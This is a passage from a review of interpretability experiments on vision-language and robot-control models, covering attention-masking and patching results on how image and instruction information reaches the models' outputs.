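| **OpenVLA**, none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Images, from actions | 1.0% | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| Line break, from actions | 53.5% | 75.5% | 70.1% |
| All text, from actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Images, while reading the input | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a direct route from images to actions, while OpenVLA needs both images and text. On LIBERO-Goal, hiding all text from π0.5's actions made no difference, but preventing images and text from attending to each other ruined performance. This suggests that information from the instruction passed into the image tokens as the model processed its input, and reached the actions through them.

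In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so the text tokens have to gather information from the image. This is consistent with the model failing completely when its text was hidden. However, the mask covered the fixed words of the prompt as well as the instruction, so the result does not show whether hiding one or both caused the failure.

In LIBERO-10, blocking attention between images and text in π0.5 reduced success to zero, but surprisingly, also hiding the text from the actions raised it to 71.5%. With both masks, the actions depended on image representations that contained no information from the instruction. This probably worked because most LIBERO-10 tasks have their own scene, so the image is often enough to identify the task. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, and success there with both masks was 10.5%, about the rate expected from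 picking a task at random.

If so, losing the instruction does not fully explain the failure with the first mask alone. Processing the text tokens without the image may also have left them in an unusual state that misled the actions. When Shi and colleagues replaced one object's name in an instruction with another, the robot's behaviour did not consistently follow the new wording, which also suggests that the scene strongly influences behaviour.

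The structural tokens should also be tested separately. Hiding the opening marker and line break lowered π0.5's LIBERO-10 score by 36 percentage points, much more than hiding the instruction did. These tokens may act as attention sinks, or they may have stored some of the instruction while the model processed it. Zeroing their attention weights instead of masking them would help distinguish these explanations.

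OpenVLA also has wider regions of sensitive layers than π0.5. When Shi and colleagues hid the images from the actions in only part of π0.5, success on LIBERO-10 fell to 4% at one depth. In OpenVLA, hiding the text reduced success to zero at several depths.

### What recurs and what depends on the task

The most common finding is that information moves from image to text in the middle layers. This pattern appears in LLaVA-1.5 and in two sizes each of the audio-visual models Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) found consistent evidence without altering attention. It estimated how much of the information that predicts the answer comes only from the image and how much comes only from the text. Across six tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image's share declined with depth, and the text's share was dominant by the final layer.

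Visual information can also reach the answer by routes other than this transfer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran models on pairs of images with the same question but different answers. They replaced the text tokens' internal states in every layer with those from the other image and left the image tokens unchanged. If the answer changed to match the other image, the model must have been relying on the text tokens for its visual information. The table shows how often the answer changed this way in Qwen3-VL-4B.

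| Task | Simple coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model thus got object names directly from the image tokens but relied on the text tokens for spatial relations. For an object's position, which of the two it used depended on the type of picture. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens became important even for naming objects. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, so their finding that no information passes directly from video to the last position may not hold for open questions.

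Hiding tokens can change the route that information takes through a model. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the models could still answer correctly by using the text tokens instead. Someone who ran only the knockout might therefore conclude that the direct route was unimportant, although the unaltered model normally used it. This is a stronger form of the self-repair found in text models, because performance hardly drops.

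The type of question also matters for video. *From Vision to Language* (2026) hid video tokens from different parts of the prompt in two models. Both models processed causal and spatial information progressively through the layers, but temporal information followed a different pattern.

A model may need to keep attending to the image while it generates a long answer. *VisiPruner* let LLaVA-1.5-7B process the image with the prompt, then removed the image tokens from the stored keys and values before the model generated the rest of the answer. Removing them from every layer lowered the score only from 62.0 to 61.7 on GQA, which has short answers, but from 31.2 to 26.1 on MM-Vet, which requires longer ones. Removing them only from layers 9 to 15 lowered the MM-Vet score to 28.3, while removing them only from layers 26 to 32 left it almost unchanged at 31.1.
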